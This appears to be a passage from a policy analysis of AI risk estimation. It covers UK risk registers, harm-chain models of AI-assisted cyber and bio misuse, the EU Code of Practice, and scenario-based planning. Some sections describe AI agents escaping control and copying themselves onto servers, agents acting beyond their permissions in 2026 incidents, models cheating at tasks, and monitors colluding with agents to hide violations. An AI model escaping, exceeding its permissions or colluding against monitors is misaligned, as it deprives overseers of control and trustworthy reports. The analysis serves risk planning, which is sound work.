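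The Inquiry recommended moving from single reasonable worst cases to a wider range of scenarios, and paying more attention to prevention and to combinations of risks. The UK Government (2025) broadly accepted this and agreed that planning should not depend on reasonable worst cases alone. It now revises the classified assessment several times a year and has written plans for catastrophic risks that include trigger points for action.

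The change has been only partial. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), published in July, still describes one reasonable worst case for each risk. Pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, not just influenza, and the 2026 register has eight linked scenarios alongside 87 standalone risks. But the guide's pandemic suggestions are mostly about coping with an outbreak, such as managing staff absences and supporting vaccination. Its readers are businesses and charities, which can do little to stop an outbreak, so this does not show that the government's own plans neglect prevention.

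More scenarios would not have solved every problem in 2020. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports the finding by the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, that all four UK governments knew early that up to 80% of the population might be infected in the reasonable worst case. Even so, she called February 2020 a "lost month" and found that the governments had relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared.

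### AI in official risk registers

The British register has no reasonable worst case for AI itself. It divides risks into acute risks, which are sudden events such as floods, and chronic risks, which do gradual damage over many years. AI is in the chronic group, along with climate change. Officials score the impact of acute risks from 1 to 5, but they assess chronic risks by a different method in the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

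AI appears in the register as something that makes acute risks worse. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, the 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyberattacks on police systems, water infrastructure, and data centres and other data infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. The guide explains that AI can make cyberattacks faster and let less skilled people carry them out.

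Two years is a long time to look ahead for such attacks. Over that period the task horizon would grow by a factor of 13 on METR's 196-day doubling trend and nearly 300 on its 89-day trend. A single likelihood for the whole period would hide how quickly the danger might be rising. Frequent updates help, but planners would learn more from separate estimates for the next six months and the following 18.

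In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the Cabinet Office that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps a separate AI risk register that includes such scenarios. He did not say how severe or likely they were, or which protections they assumed. Businesses and local emergency planners cannot use a worst case without those details.

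Treating AI only as a chronic risk is hard to justify when part of the danger is sudden. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets out separate step-by-step pathways for sudden and gradual loss of control. Gradual loss fits the chronic group, but sudden loss would need an emergency response, as a power cut does. The government seems to be moving in that direction. According to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government announced in October that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems. The classified assessment may also contain an AI case that the public cannot see.

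Official assessments in the United States had a more basic gap. In December 2024 GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed assessments of AI risk in critical sectors of the economy and found that none measured both how much harm an event would do and how probable it was. Without both measurements, officials cannot tell a reasonable worst case from a very unlikely one.

An Australian exercise suggests that officials could at least attempt a register entry. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how 64 experts used the British method to assess five national-scale AI threats, including unreliable actions by AI agents, and concluded that current safeguards were inadequate. Their scores are judgements about events with little or no record, so they are better for comparing the threats than for setting a budget.

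### Testing the method on loss of control

A planner can make the same six choices for loss of control. The table compares SPI-M-O's July case with an invented one, in which AI agents escape from a developer's computers and copy themselves onto rented servers.

| Choice | SPI-M-O's July 2020 case | Invented loss-of-control case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | How much hospital capacity to prepare | How to shut down the agents and keep essential services running |
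| Period | July 2020 to March 2021 | The first three months after the escape |
| Measure of severity | Deaths, admissions and beds | Days without essential services |
| Pessimistic assumptions | Weak measures and continued spread | Nobody notices for 30 days, and copies reach several countries |
| Protections that work | Contact tracing, and government action in September | Most data centres obey shutdown orders, and offline backups survive |
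| Cases left out | Faster growth than in the agreed scenario | Any in which people never regain control |

Such a case could be useful without a precise probability. It would show whether officials know whom to call and have the legal power to order a shutdown, and which hospitals cannot work without their cloud provider. Planners could also learn something from smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. However, incidents that people stopped are weak evidence about agents capable enough to resist being stopped.

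The parameters are much harder to set than they were for COVID-19. SPI-M-O could reject a value of R because no other country had seen anything close to it. Nobody has a comparable record of how quickly escaped agents spread, so the 30 days in the table is a guess without a percentile. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for analysts to trace each pathway from hazard to harm and estimate its likelihood and severity. Such estimates would make the guesses easier to challenge, even if the numbers remained poor.

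The last row of the table has a more serious problem. SPI-M-O set its limits by plausibility, but the invented case excludes permanent loss of control because no emergency plan would help with it. That limit is sensible for a plan to restore services, but it does not mean the excluded outcomes are unlikely. The register's impact scale would not show the difference either, because a national power cut already scores 5, the maximum, and human extinction could score no higher.

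The excluded outcomes may account for most of the expected harm. Suppose the chance of an event worse than *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α), a pattern in which extreme events are much more common than under a bell curve. If α is greater than 1, the worst fraction *p* of events causes a share of the expected harm equal to

$$p^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

If α is 2, the worst 1% of events causes 10% of the expected harm. If α is 1.1, the worst 1% causes 66%, so a planner who prepares only for events up to the 99th percentile leaves out about two-thirds of the expected harm. If α is 1 or less, the average harm is infinite unless something limits it, such as the number of people alive. Nobody has enough data on AI accidents to estimate α.

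A reasonable worst case can therefore help a government prepare for a loss of control that people can still reverse. It is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention, or whether a developer should release a model that might escape. Those decisions depend on the chance of an irreversible outcome and on how much a safeguard would reduce that chance. If officials used only the reversible case, they would again be planning for the effects of a disaster and neglecting ways to prevent it.

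## Turning capability scenarios into estimates of harm

A planner deciding how much to spend on preventing AI misuse needs an estimate of the harm, which capability scenarios do not contain. Analysts usually get from a scenario to a figure for harm by estimating a series of factors separately and multiplying them.

### The harm chain

For a repeated harm such as cyberattacks on companies, the expected loss in a year is

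$$H = N \times f \times p \times D \times (1-r)$$

Here *N* is the number of people or groups able and willing to attack, *f* is the number of attempts each makes per year, and *p* is the chance an attempt succeeds against existing defences. *D* is the damage from each success, and *r* is the share of the loss that new defences prevent.

A capability forecast is most useful for estimating *p*, but this still takes some work because an attack usually has several steps. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the steps before. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of eight steps succeeds 1.7% of the time. A model that raises every chance to 70% more than triples the overall figure, to 5.8%, so modest help throughout an attack can greatly increase the chance of success. Defenders can reduce that 5.8% to 0.6% by adding a ninth step that stops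 nine attackers in ten.

The forecast is also somewhat relevant to *N*, since better models let less skilled people attack, but it doesn't cover how many of them want to. A capability forecast leaves out most of what is needed to estimate harm. The number of attempts depends on attackers' time, money and fear of arrest. Damage depends on what the victims have to lose and whether their backups work, and the value of new defences depends on how quickly people install them.

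### £10 million, £42 million or £160 million

Suppose five criminal groups each attack a country's hospitals twice a year. Each of these ten attacks has a 2% chance of success, and each success costs £50 million. Ignoring new defences, the expected loss is £10 million a year.

The analyst is unsure of all three numbers and gives each a 90% interval that extends five times either way. There could be between 2 and 50 attempts, a success rate between 0.4% and 10%, and damage between £10 million and £250 million. If the factors are independent and lognormal, their product is lognormal too. Each factor's logarithm has a standard deviation of ln 5 / 1.645, or 0.98, and the product's is √3 times as large, which makes *s* = 1.69. With a median *M* of £10 million,

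$$\text{mean} = M e^{s^2/2} \approx £42\text{ million}, \qquad \text{95th percentile} = M e^{1.645s} \approx £160\text{ million}$$

The mean is four times the median because the high values are much further from the median than the low ones are.

The choice of figure can change a planner's decision. Suppose a safeguard costs £15 million a year and would halve the losses. It would save £5 million based on the median loss, which is less than it costs, but £21 million based on the mean, which is more. A government that can absorb occasional losses should use the mean, because it reflects what attacks will cost in the long run. The 95th percentile is better for checking whether a plan would still be adequate if the analyst's central estimates were far too low.

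With the central values, there is an 82% chance that no attack succeeds in a given year and the loss is zero, so none of the three figures describes a typical year. A hospital group that wants to know whether it would survive an attack needs the cost of a single successful one. At the 95th percentile that cost is £250 million, which a reserve of £160 million would not cover.

The result also depends on whether the factors are correlated. If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean rises from £42 million to about £180 million, even though each factor's interval stays the same. More capable AI could easily produce such a correlation, which also matters when planners combine pessimistic values for several factors.

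Even a perfect capability forecast would leave the estimate of harm very uncertain. If the analyst learned that the success rate was exactly 2%, the mean would fall to £26 million and the 95th percentile to £97 million. But the 95th percentile would still be nearly ten times the median, because the other two factors would be as uncertain as before.

The next table applies the chain to three invented scenarios.

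| Scenario | Attempts a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Share removed by new defences | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 2% | £50 million | 0% | £10 million |
| Slow AI progress, few new defences | 15 | 2.5% | £50 million | 10% | £17 million |
| Fast AI progress, strong new defences | 40 | 6% | £60 million | 85% | £22 million |
| Fast AI progress, few new defences | 40 | 6% | £60 million | 10% | £130 million |

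Fast progress with strong defences costs £22 million, only a little more than slow progress with weak ones. With weak defences, fast progress costs £130 million. A table based on capability alone would have a single row for fast progress and no basis for choosing between the two figures. The British scenarios for 2030 give security its own axis, so planners can consider it separately from capability.

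Forecasters can also estimate the loss directly instead of deriving it step by step from a capability scenario. LEAP's experts did this for cybercrime, and their median estimate for 2031 was about 50% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. An analyst whose step-by-step estimate shows a tenfold increase should be able to explain which step those experts underestimated.

### Nine models of cyber risk

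*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, was one of the first systematic attempts to fill in such a chain. The team built nine models of attacks ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model uses the first four factors of the harm chain. The team first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then asked how each would change as AI solved harder tasks on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

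No data connect a benchmark score to the number of criminals, so the team had to rely on judgement. It asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. For every factor and level of difficulty, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and revised them. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

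A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates. Each run took its estimates of all the factors from one expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stayed together. This is a sensible way to preserve the correlation between factors without estimating it.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no useful AI, and much higher if AI could solve every benchmark task. No single factor was the main cause of the increase in every scenario. Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues measured each one's contribution by the logarithm of its increase. For example, if AI doubled the number of attempts and tripled their success rate, losses would rise sixfold, and the success rate would account for 61% of the rise.

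In the other two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical intervals than the baseline had, which lowers the mean by itself. In the hospital example, narrowing the interval for damage from a factor of five either way to a factor of two would cut the mean from £42 million to £28 million, with every median unchanged. At least part of the apparent benefit therefore came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty.

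In the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates sometimes produced an increase in total risk more than ten times larger. If the simulated experts were equally conservative in the other eight scenarios, the results for those scenarios are too low. The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for a factor with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

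Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and leave out any response by defenders, both of which push the estimates up. They also leave out new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates down. They warn that experts probably do not properly account for rare, extremely costly attacks.

The most important omission may be how defenders respond. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. It could make software cheap to fix and give a small hospital the equivalent of a full-time security team. But he accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, and Murray and colleagues expect the same. If they are right, *r* starts near zero and rises later, so a single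 estimate for the next five years would hide the most dangerous period.

### Expert estimates of biological risk

Cyberattacks are common enough to give analysts some data, but biological attacks are so rare that estimates of AI's effect on them depend almost entirely on judgement.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The experts' medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

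| Condition | Median annual chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do advanced virus work | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from bypassing a model's restrictions, and a legal duty on synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. The median expert estimated that they would remove about 90% of the increase. This is a direct but untested estimate of *r*.

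The order of the two middle rows is strange, because success by half of non-experts in a real laboratory should be more alarming than a good test score. The test score's median was higher by a quarter of a percentage point, a difference that means little here. The experts may have imagined that an AI able to pass the test would have other dangerous abilities as well, or the difference may be noise.

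Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should then have been 1.5%. But later that year, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a slightly broader event and got a median of 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). These were different groups, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Still, the gap suggests that when people imagine AI passing a test in the future, they picture a more dangerous world than the one in which it actually passes.

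Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated each link separately for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In his scenario, AI helps much more with both laboratory work and planning. The number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the newly able people belong to groups he considers less likely to try. The chance that an attack leads to an epidemic and the number of deaths that would follow stay the same.

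In his model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Like the hospital figures, these are long-run averages, and nearly every year would have no deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates were a rise in annual probability from 0.1% to 0.6% and in expected annual deaths from 2,000 to 8,000.

The agreement is less impressive once the intervals are included. Righetti's 90% interval for the chance without better AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, and 1.4% is higher than his central estimate with better AI. Much of this uncertainty is about factors that AI capability does not determine. The share of people who would try is especially hard to estimate, partly because the public record misses many cases. For one poison, known American cases imply a rate of about 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that the true figure was above ten.

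Righetti also points out that the steps are not independent. People who succeed at a difficult first step are probably unusually capable or determined, so their chances at the next are better than average. Multiplying the average success rates for each step would therefore underestimate the risk.

### What the trial of novices tested

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that a claim about biological risk from AI needs a sound account of how AI could cause harm and a robust way of testing it. They found that existing studies were often speculative. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested one step in how AI could cause harm much more rigorously.

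In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of the time without the usual safety filters. Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

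The researchers chose the size of the trial expecting far more people to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which makes some benefit more likely than none.

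Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 respondents to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, about five times the true figure, and virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasters who usually underestimate AI on benchmarks overestimated it here, so raising this forecast to correct for that tendency would have made it worse.

The respondents' median for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the result. Parry and colleagues also asked for forecasts if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. That fivefold improvement raised the median only from 0.3% to 0.7%, and a 50% success rate with AI raised it to 1.3%. Both answers roughly fit the assumption that a third of the existing risk comes from people whose success depends on this kind of skill, and the rest from experts,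 accidents and other causes. On that assumption, a 1.4-fold improvement would raise the total risk by about 14%, and a 2.62-fold improvement would raise it by a little over half.

The trial cannot show what later models would do. It ended on 22 August 2025, and the newest model in it, Claude Opus 4.1, had been available for only four days. The upper limit of 2.62 reflects uncertainty about the models of that summer, so later models could exceed it. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst case, because people are getting better at using AI and developers are building specialised tools on top of it. The trial also gave participants a laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so it did not test whether anyone could complete a whole project alone.

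The result might not hold for other links, even with the same generation of AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models let people with limited training perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done at a computer. Hands-on work seems to have been the bottleneck in 2025. A planner should therefore treat computer-based and hands-on work as separate links, and update each when someone repeats the test with newer models. Parry and colleagues' respondents expect the success rate with AI to reach only 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one.

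### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Union wants developers to do some of this analysis themselves. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

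For each systemic risk it identifies, a provider writes scenarios of how its model could lead to harm. These are much narrower than the OECD's scenarios for 2030, because each follows a path from one model to one kind of harm. The provider decides how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be. It then uses them to model the risk with state-of-the-art methods, and estimates how probable and severe the harm is.

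This is close to the harm chain, except that the estimate need not be a number. A provider can use a probability distribution, a score, a risk matrix or a description in words. That flexibility is reasonable for loss of control, where a precise figure would be misleading. But it also lets a provider call a cyber risk "moderate" without saying how many attackers it assumed, in which case an outside expert could not tell which link in the chain to dispute.

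The Code also requires providers to define which levels of risk they will accept. Providers must base these levels on what the model can do, but can choose whether to include estimates of the resulting harm. Murray and colleagues criticise the general practice of relying on capability thresholds, because a developer that never measures the risk cannot know whether its safeguards have reduced it enough. The Code only partly fixes this, since providers have to estimate the harm but can still make the final decision on capability alone.

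### Loss of control and the agent incidents of 2026

There is no record of loss-of-control catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. According to the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, an AI system would need to outpace the measures against it, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off to threaten humanity's existence. Many of the experts the government consulted thought this highly unlikely, but the government found too little evidence to rule it out. An analyst can estimate how likely each condition is, given that the earlier ones are met.

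The agent incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the unauthorised activity that OpenAI reported to more than 100 organisations, provide evidence about the early part of that chain. It is no longer reasonable to assume that agents stay within their permissions, or that a developer notices promptly when they don't. Investigators could also use these cases to measure how long unauthorised activity goes undiscovered, which would be better than guessing 30 days for a reasonable worst case.

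It is much harder to get from these incidents to the probability of a catastrophe. If *n* independent and similar incidents have all ended without one, the highest catastrophic share *q* that fits the record at the 95% level is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works when *n* is large. For 100 incidents, the upper limit *q* is about 3%. At 100 incidents a year, that would allow about three catastrophes a year, but the record is also consistent with none in a million years. The incidents were also not independent. Many involved agents from the same company, perhaps with the same fault, so they may amount to only a handful of separate cases. With five separate cases, the upper limit is 45%.

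The count is also unreliable. It rose because OpenAI searched for cases, and other developers may not have searched as hard. It can't be converted into a rate without the number of tasks that agents completed properly, and a rate for 2026 would not apply to agents that can resist being stopped.

The incidents also do little to settle the disagreement between optimists and pessimists, since both could have expected them. Suppose incidents like these had an 80% chance of happening if AI is on course for a catastrophe and a 60% chance if it is not. Bayes' rule would then raise an optimist's 1% estimate of catastrophe to 1.3% and a pessimist's 20% estimate to 25%. Both should be more worried, but they would still be about as far apart.

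Finding out why the agents acted as they did would provide more useful evidence. In his essay for Windows on Theory, Barak argues that current models have "bounded misalignment", meaning that they may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but do not generally pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing a goal of their own. If he is right, developers can use AI systems to monitor each other. Three independent monitors that each miss 20% of violations would all miss a given violation only 0.8% of the time. If the monitors colluded with the agent, all three could let every violation through, and adding more would not help.

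An incident in which an agent broke rules to complete its assigned task would fit Barak's view, but one in which several systems covered for each other in pursuit of an unrelated goal would count heavily against that view, even if no damage resulted. A count of incidents that leaves out motive would therefore omit the most important difference between them. Barak does not rule out a loss of control, but he expects some warning signs first.

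Planners can still make some decisions without agreeing on a probability, by working out how high it would have to be to change the answer. If a safeguard costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the annual chance of a catastrophe that would cost *L*, it is worth buying when that chance exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{rL}$$

A safeguard that costs £100 million a year and removes a tenth of the chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.1% a year. Two experts who put the chance at 0.5% and 5% disagree by a factor of ten, but both should buy the safeguard. They would still need to agree on *r*, the fraction of the risk it removes, which we can't learn from the incidents of 2026 either. The method is less useful for human extinction, because people do not agree on a value for *L*, the size of the loss.

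## Planning with forecasts and scenarios together

Whether a decision needs a forecast or a set of scenarios depends on how long it takes to carry out and how long it then lasts. An institute that tests AI models can hire contractors in two months and keep them for six. A parliament may take two years to pass a law that stays in force for twenty. The table gives rough periods for four decisions.

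| Decision | Time to carry out | How long the commitment lasts | Suitable basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring evaluators for the next quarter | 1–2 months | 3–6 months | Consensus forecast of model releases |
| Upgrading security before a developer's next model | 3–6 months | About a year | Forecast for that model, projection for its successor |
| Building a national computing centre | 2–3 years | 5–10 years | Scenarios |
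| Passing an AI liability law | 1–3 years | 10 years or more | Scenarios |

For short commitments, a forecast lets the planner weigh the cost of preparing too much against the cost of preparing too little. Suppose an institute is deciding how many models it should be able to test next quarter. If each model it fails to test costs *u* and each unused test slot costs *o*, it should prepare for the number of releases at the percentile

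$$\frac{u}{u+o}$$

If a missed test is four times as bad as an unused testing slot, an institute that tests major AI releases should prepare enough slots for the 80th percentile of the forecast number of releases. If the median forecast is eight releases and the 80th percentile is eleven, it should prepare eleven slots. Scenarios without probabilities have no 80th percentile, so they can't be used to set the number of slots this way.

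Many long-term commitments include shorter-term ones. For example, a law can create a regulator that sets capability thresholds every year. Lawmakers can use scenarios to decide what powers the regulator needs, while the regulator uses forecasts to set the next year's threshold. A government can also build half a computing centre and pay for an option on the neighbouring land, which is worthwhile if it expects to know much more in two years.

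### GO-Science's three exercises

The UK Government recommends exercises for officials who use its AI scenarios. In backcasting, they describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to produce a roadmap of the steps that would lead there, separating what Britain controls from what it can only influence. In a stress test, they check a proposed policy against all five scenarios and note where it fails, who gains or loses, and what they should change now.

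In the remaining exercise, officials ask how a shock would affect their plans and whether it would make some scenarios more likely. The shock can be a policy that fails unexpectedly, a trend that stops or an event that nobody expected. For example, agreed safety checks might fail because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use. Shocks can also be good news. If industry safety standards won universal support, a government could be left with no plan for using the opportunity.

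A roadmap from backcasting needs its own stress test. If officials work backwards from Augmented Growth, some of their steps will probably rely on international safety standards, because allies agree on them in that scenario. Those steps would fail in Transformation Economy, where countries barely cooperate. Backcasting also requires choosing a preferred future, which is a political decision for ministers.

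### The health department's three scenarios

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British set of scenarios to test its own strategy. It assumed high AI capability because it considered the important question for health to be how the country would use, govern and benefit from AI. It therefore kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier, the two scenarios in which progress slows.

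Officials extended the three scenarios further ahead to put the system under more extreme pressure. They compared the scenarios' effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector to check whether the scenarios were credible and complete.

The reason for dropping Slow Burn and Open Frontier is weaker than it looks, because AI in both is still well ahead of the systems of 2026. Slow Burn stands out because public opposition deters some uses in healthcare, liability concerns limit what AI may do alone, and many start-ups collapse after a market correction in 2028, so a hospital could lose the supplier of its scheduling software. In Open Frontier, attackers generally outpace defenders, which matters to any hospital that depends on its computers.

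The department said it was treating the depth of adoption as uncertain, but all three scenarios it kept have adoption scores of 4 or 5. Suppose it planned to train fewer radiologists because AI would read most scans. The plan might pass all three stress tests without anyone asking what would happen if patients or regulators refused to accept AI readings. Training specialists takes years, so the department could not quickly correct the resulting shortage.

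There is a reasonable case for its choice. Officials have limited time, and fast progress probably strains a health system more than slow progress does. AI could also still become highly capable in the 2030s after a slowdown. The three scenarios are therefore suitable for finding out what might overwhelm the system, but much less suitable for deciding how much to spend in advance. The department should bring back at least Slow Burn for any commitment that is hard to reverse.

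### Canada's national security exercise

Canadian officials also focused on fast progress. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. The roughly 30 participants included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

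*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, presents five scenarios for 2030. The organisers chose them from the 30 combinations of five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. AI stalls in one scenario and stops just short of AGI in another. The other three involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks. Several developers control it in one, a single developer does in another, and nobody does in the third.

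The organisers preferred extreme scenarios because they are harder to deal with and governments usually neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they thought humans were highly unlikely to control it, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. These are good reasons to choose such scenarios for an exercise about neglected dangers, but they aren't evidence that superintelligence is likely.

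The group discussing the stall concluded that wider use of existing AI would transform national security even without better models. It worried that many services would come to depend on the same few systems. The group discussing near-AGI systems feared that people would permanently lose skills they had handed over to AI, and suggested an incident-reporting system like the one in aviation. For a superintelligence under American control, participants saw nuclear war as the main risk, since a rival might attack before the gap became too large. A rival might attack merely because it believed that the United States had such a system.

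Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide possible responses into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Better incident monitoring and stronger cyber defences are no-regrets measures. The usual approach is to carry out the no-regrets measures and only prepare the bets, but they argue that governments may need to carry out both as soon as possible because progress could be sudden and the stakes are high.

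That advice cannot apply to every bet, because some conflict. For a stall, the list includes removing regulatory obstacles to rapid AI adoption, while for near-AGI systems it includes international limits on the overall level of adoption, if needed. A government could draft both policies but not follow both at once. It should start early on bets that take a long time to prepare, such as an international agreement, and wait for more evidence on those that would be costly if the scenario did not occur.

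### Three plans and three decision rules

Suppose a government can prepare fully for possible harm from AI, prepare in stages or wait. The table gives invented losses in billions of pounds, including the cost of preparing. A plan's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss of any plan in that scenario.

| Plan | Progress stalls | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Worst loss | Largest regret |
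|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Prepare fully | 35 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 |

A planner who wants to minimise the worst-case loss should prepare fully, because no scenario then costs more than £35 billion, while one who wants to minimise the maximum regret should prepare in stages. Neither rule uses probabilities, but a planner who has them can compare expected losses instead.

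| Probability of stall, continuation and acceleration | Wait | Prepare in stages | Prepare fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 11 | 14 | 34 |
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 29 | 21 | 32.5 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 72 | 43 | 30.5 |

Each plan has the smallest expected loss in one row, but planners who disagree about the probabilities may still choose the same plan. If continued progress has a 30% chance, preparing in stages is best whenever the chance of acceleration is between 2% and about 37%. Two advisers who put acceleration at 5% and 35% would therefore both choose to prepare in stages.

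The rules that don't use probabilities are sensitive to which scenarios and plans the planner includes. Looking only at the worst loss gives great weight to the most extreme scenario included, however unlikely it is. Regret depends on which plans are being compared. Suppose someone proposes an emergency programme that would cost £90 billion if progress stalls, £60 billion if it continues and £10 billion if it accelerates. Its largest regret is £90 billion, so a planner following the regret rule would reject it. But including it in the comparison raises the largest regret of preparing in stages to £50 billion, which makes full preparation the preferred plan.

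Leaving out a scenario can have the same effect. Without the stall scenario, the largest regret of full preparation falls from 35 to 10, and the regret rule again ranks full preparation above staged preparation. The health department ran a similar risk when it dropped its two slow-progress scenarios, the ones most likely to show that it had prepared too much.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to have plans. The table also helps test this argument. With a 5% chance of acceleration and the other probabilities in the first row, waiting is still cheaper than full preparation. Full preparation would be cheaper only if the loss from waiting under acceleration were above £560 billion instead of £100 billion. A catastrophe could easily cost that much, so the argument is sound for catastrophic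 risks that preparation can reduce. It does not justify every expensive measure against smaller harms.

Planners should usually start by finding the range of probabilities over which each plan is best, and use another rule only if their estimates fall in more than one range. In that case, minimizing regret is reasonable if a government can recover from the losses. If one of the losses would be permanent, limiting the worst case deserves more weight.

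### Signposts, triggers and lead times

An adaptive plan partly avoids this choice by starting with modest measures and adding others when a signpost appears. The signpost becomes a trigger when planners agree in advance what they will do if they see it. Suppose the government prepares in stages, and a trigger lets it expand the programme early enough to cut the loss from £60 billion to £35 billion if progress accelerates. The worst loss is then no higher than with full preparation, and the largest regret is only £10 billion.

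The adaptive plan has a smaller expected loss than full preparation only if the trigger works in time in more than 83% of cases where progress accelerates, given the probabilities in the last row of the second table. False alarms would raise this threshold, because a government that expanded the programme during a stall would pay for preparation it did not need.

A trigger has to come before the harm by at least the time needed to notice it, decide what to do and carry out the measure. If these take *L* days in total and a capability doubles every *d* days, a measure meant to be ready when the capability reaches *H* needs a trigger no higher than

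$$H \times 2^{-L/d}$$

Suppose planners expect a serious danger once released models reach a 50% task horizon of 160 hours. Testing a new model takes one month, ministers take two months to decide, and the protective measure takes nine months, so the process must be triggered a year ahead, at a shorter horizon. That trigger should be about 44 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or about 9 hours if it doubles every 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed 9 hours in February 2026, so on the faster trend a government still choosing its trigger would already be late.

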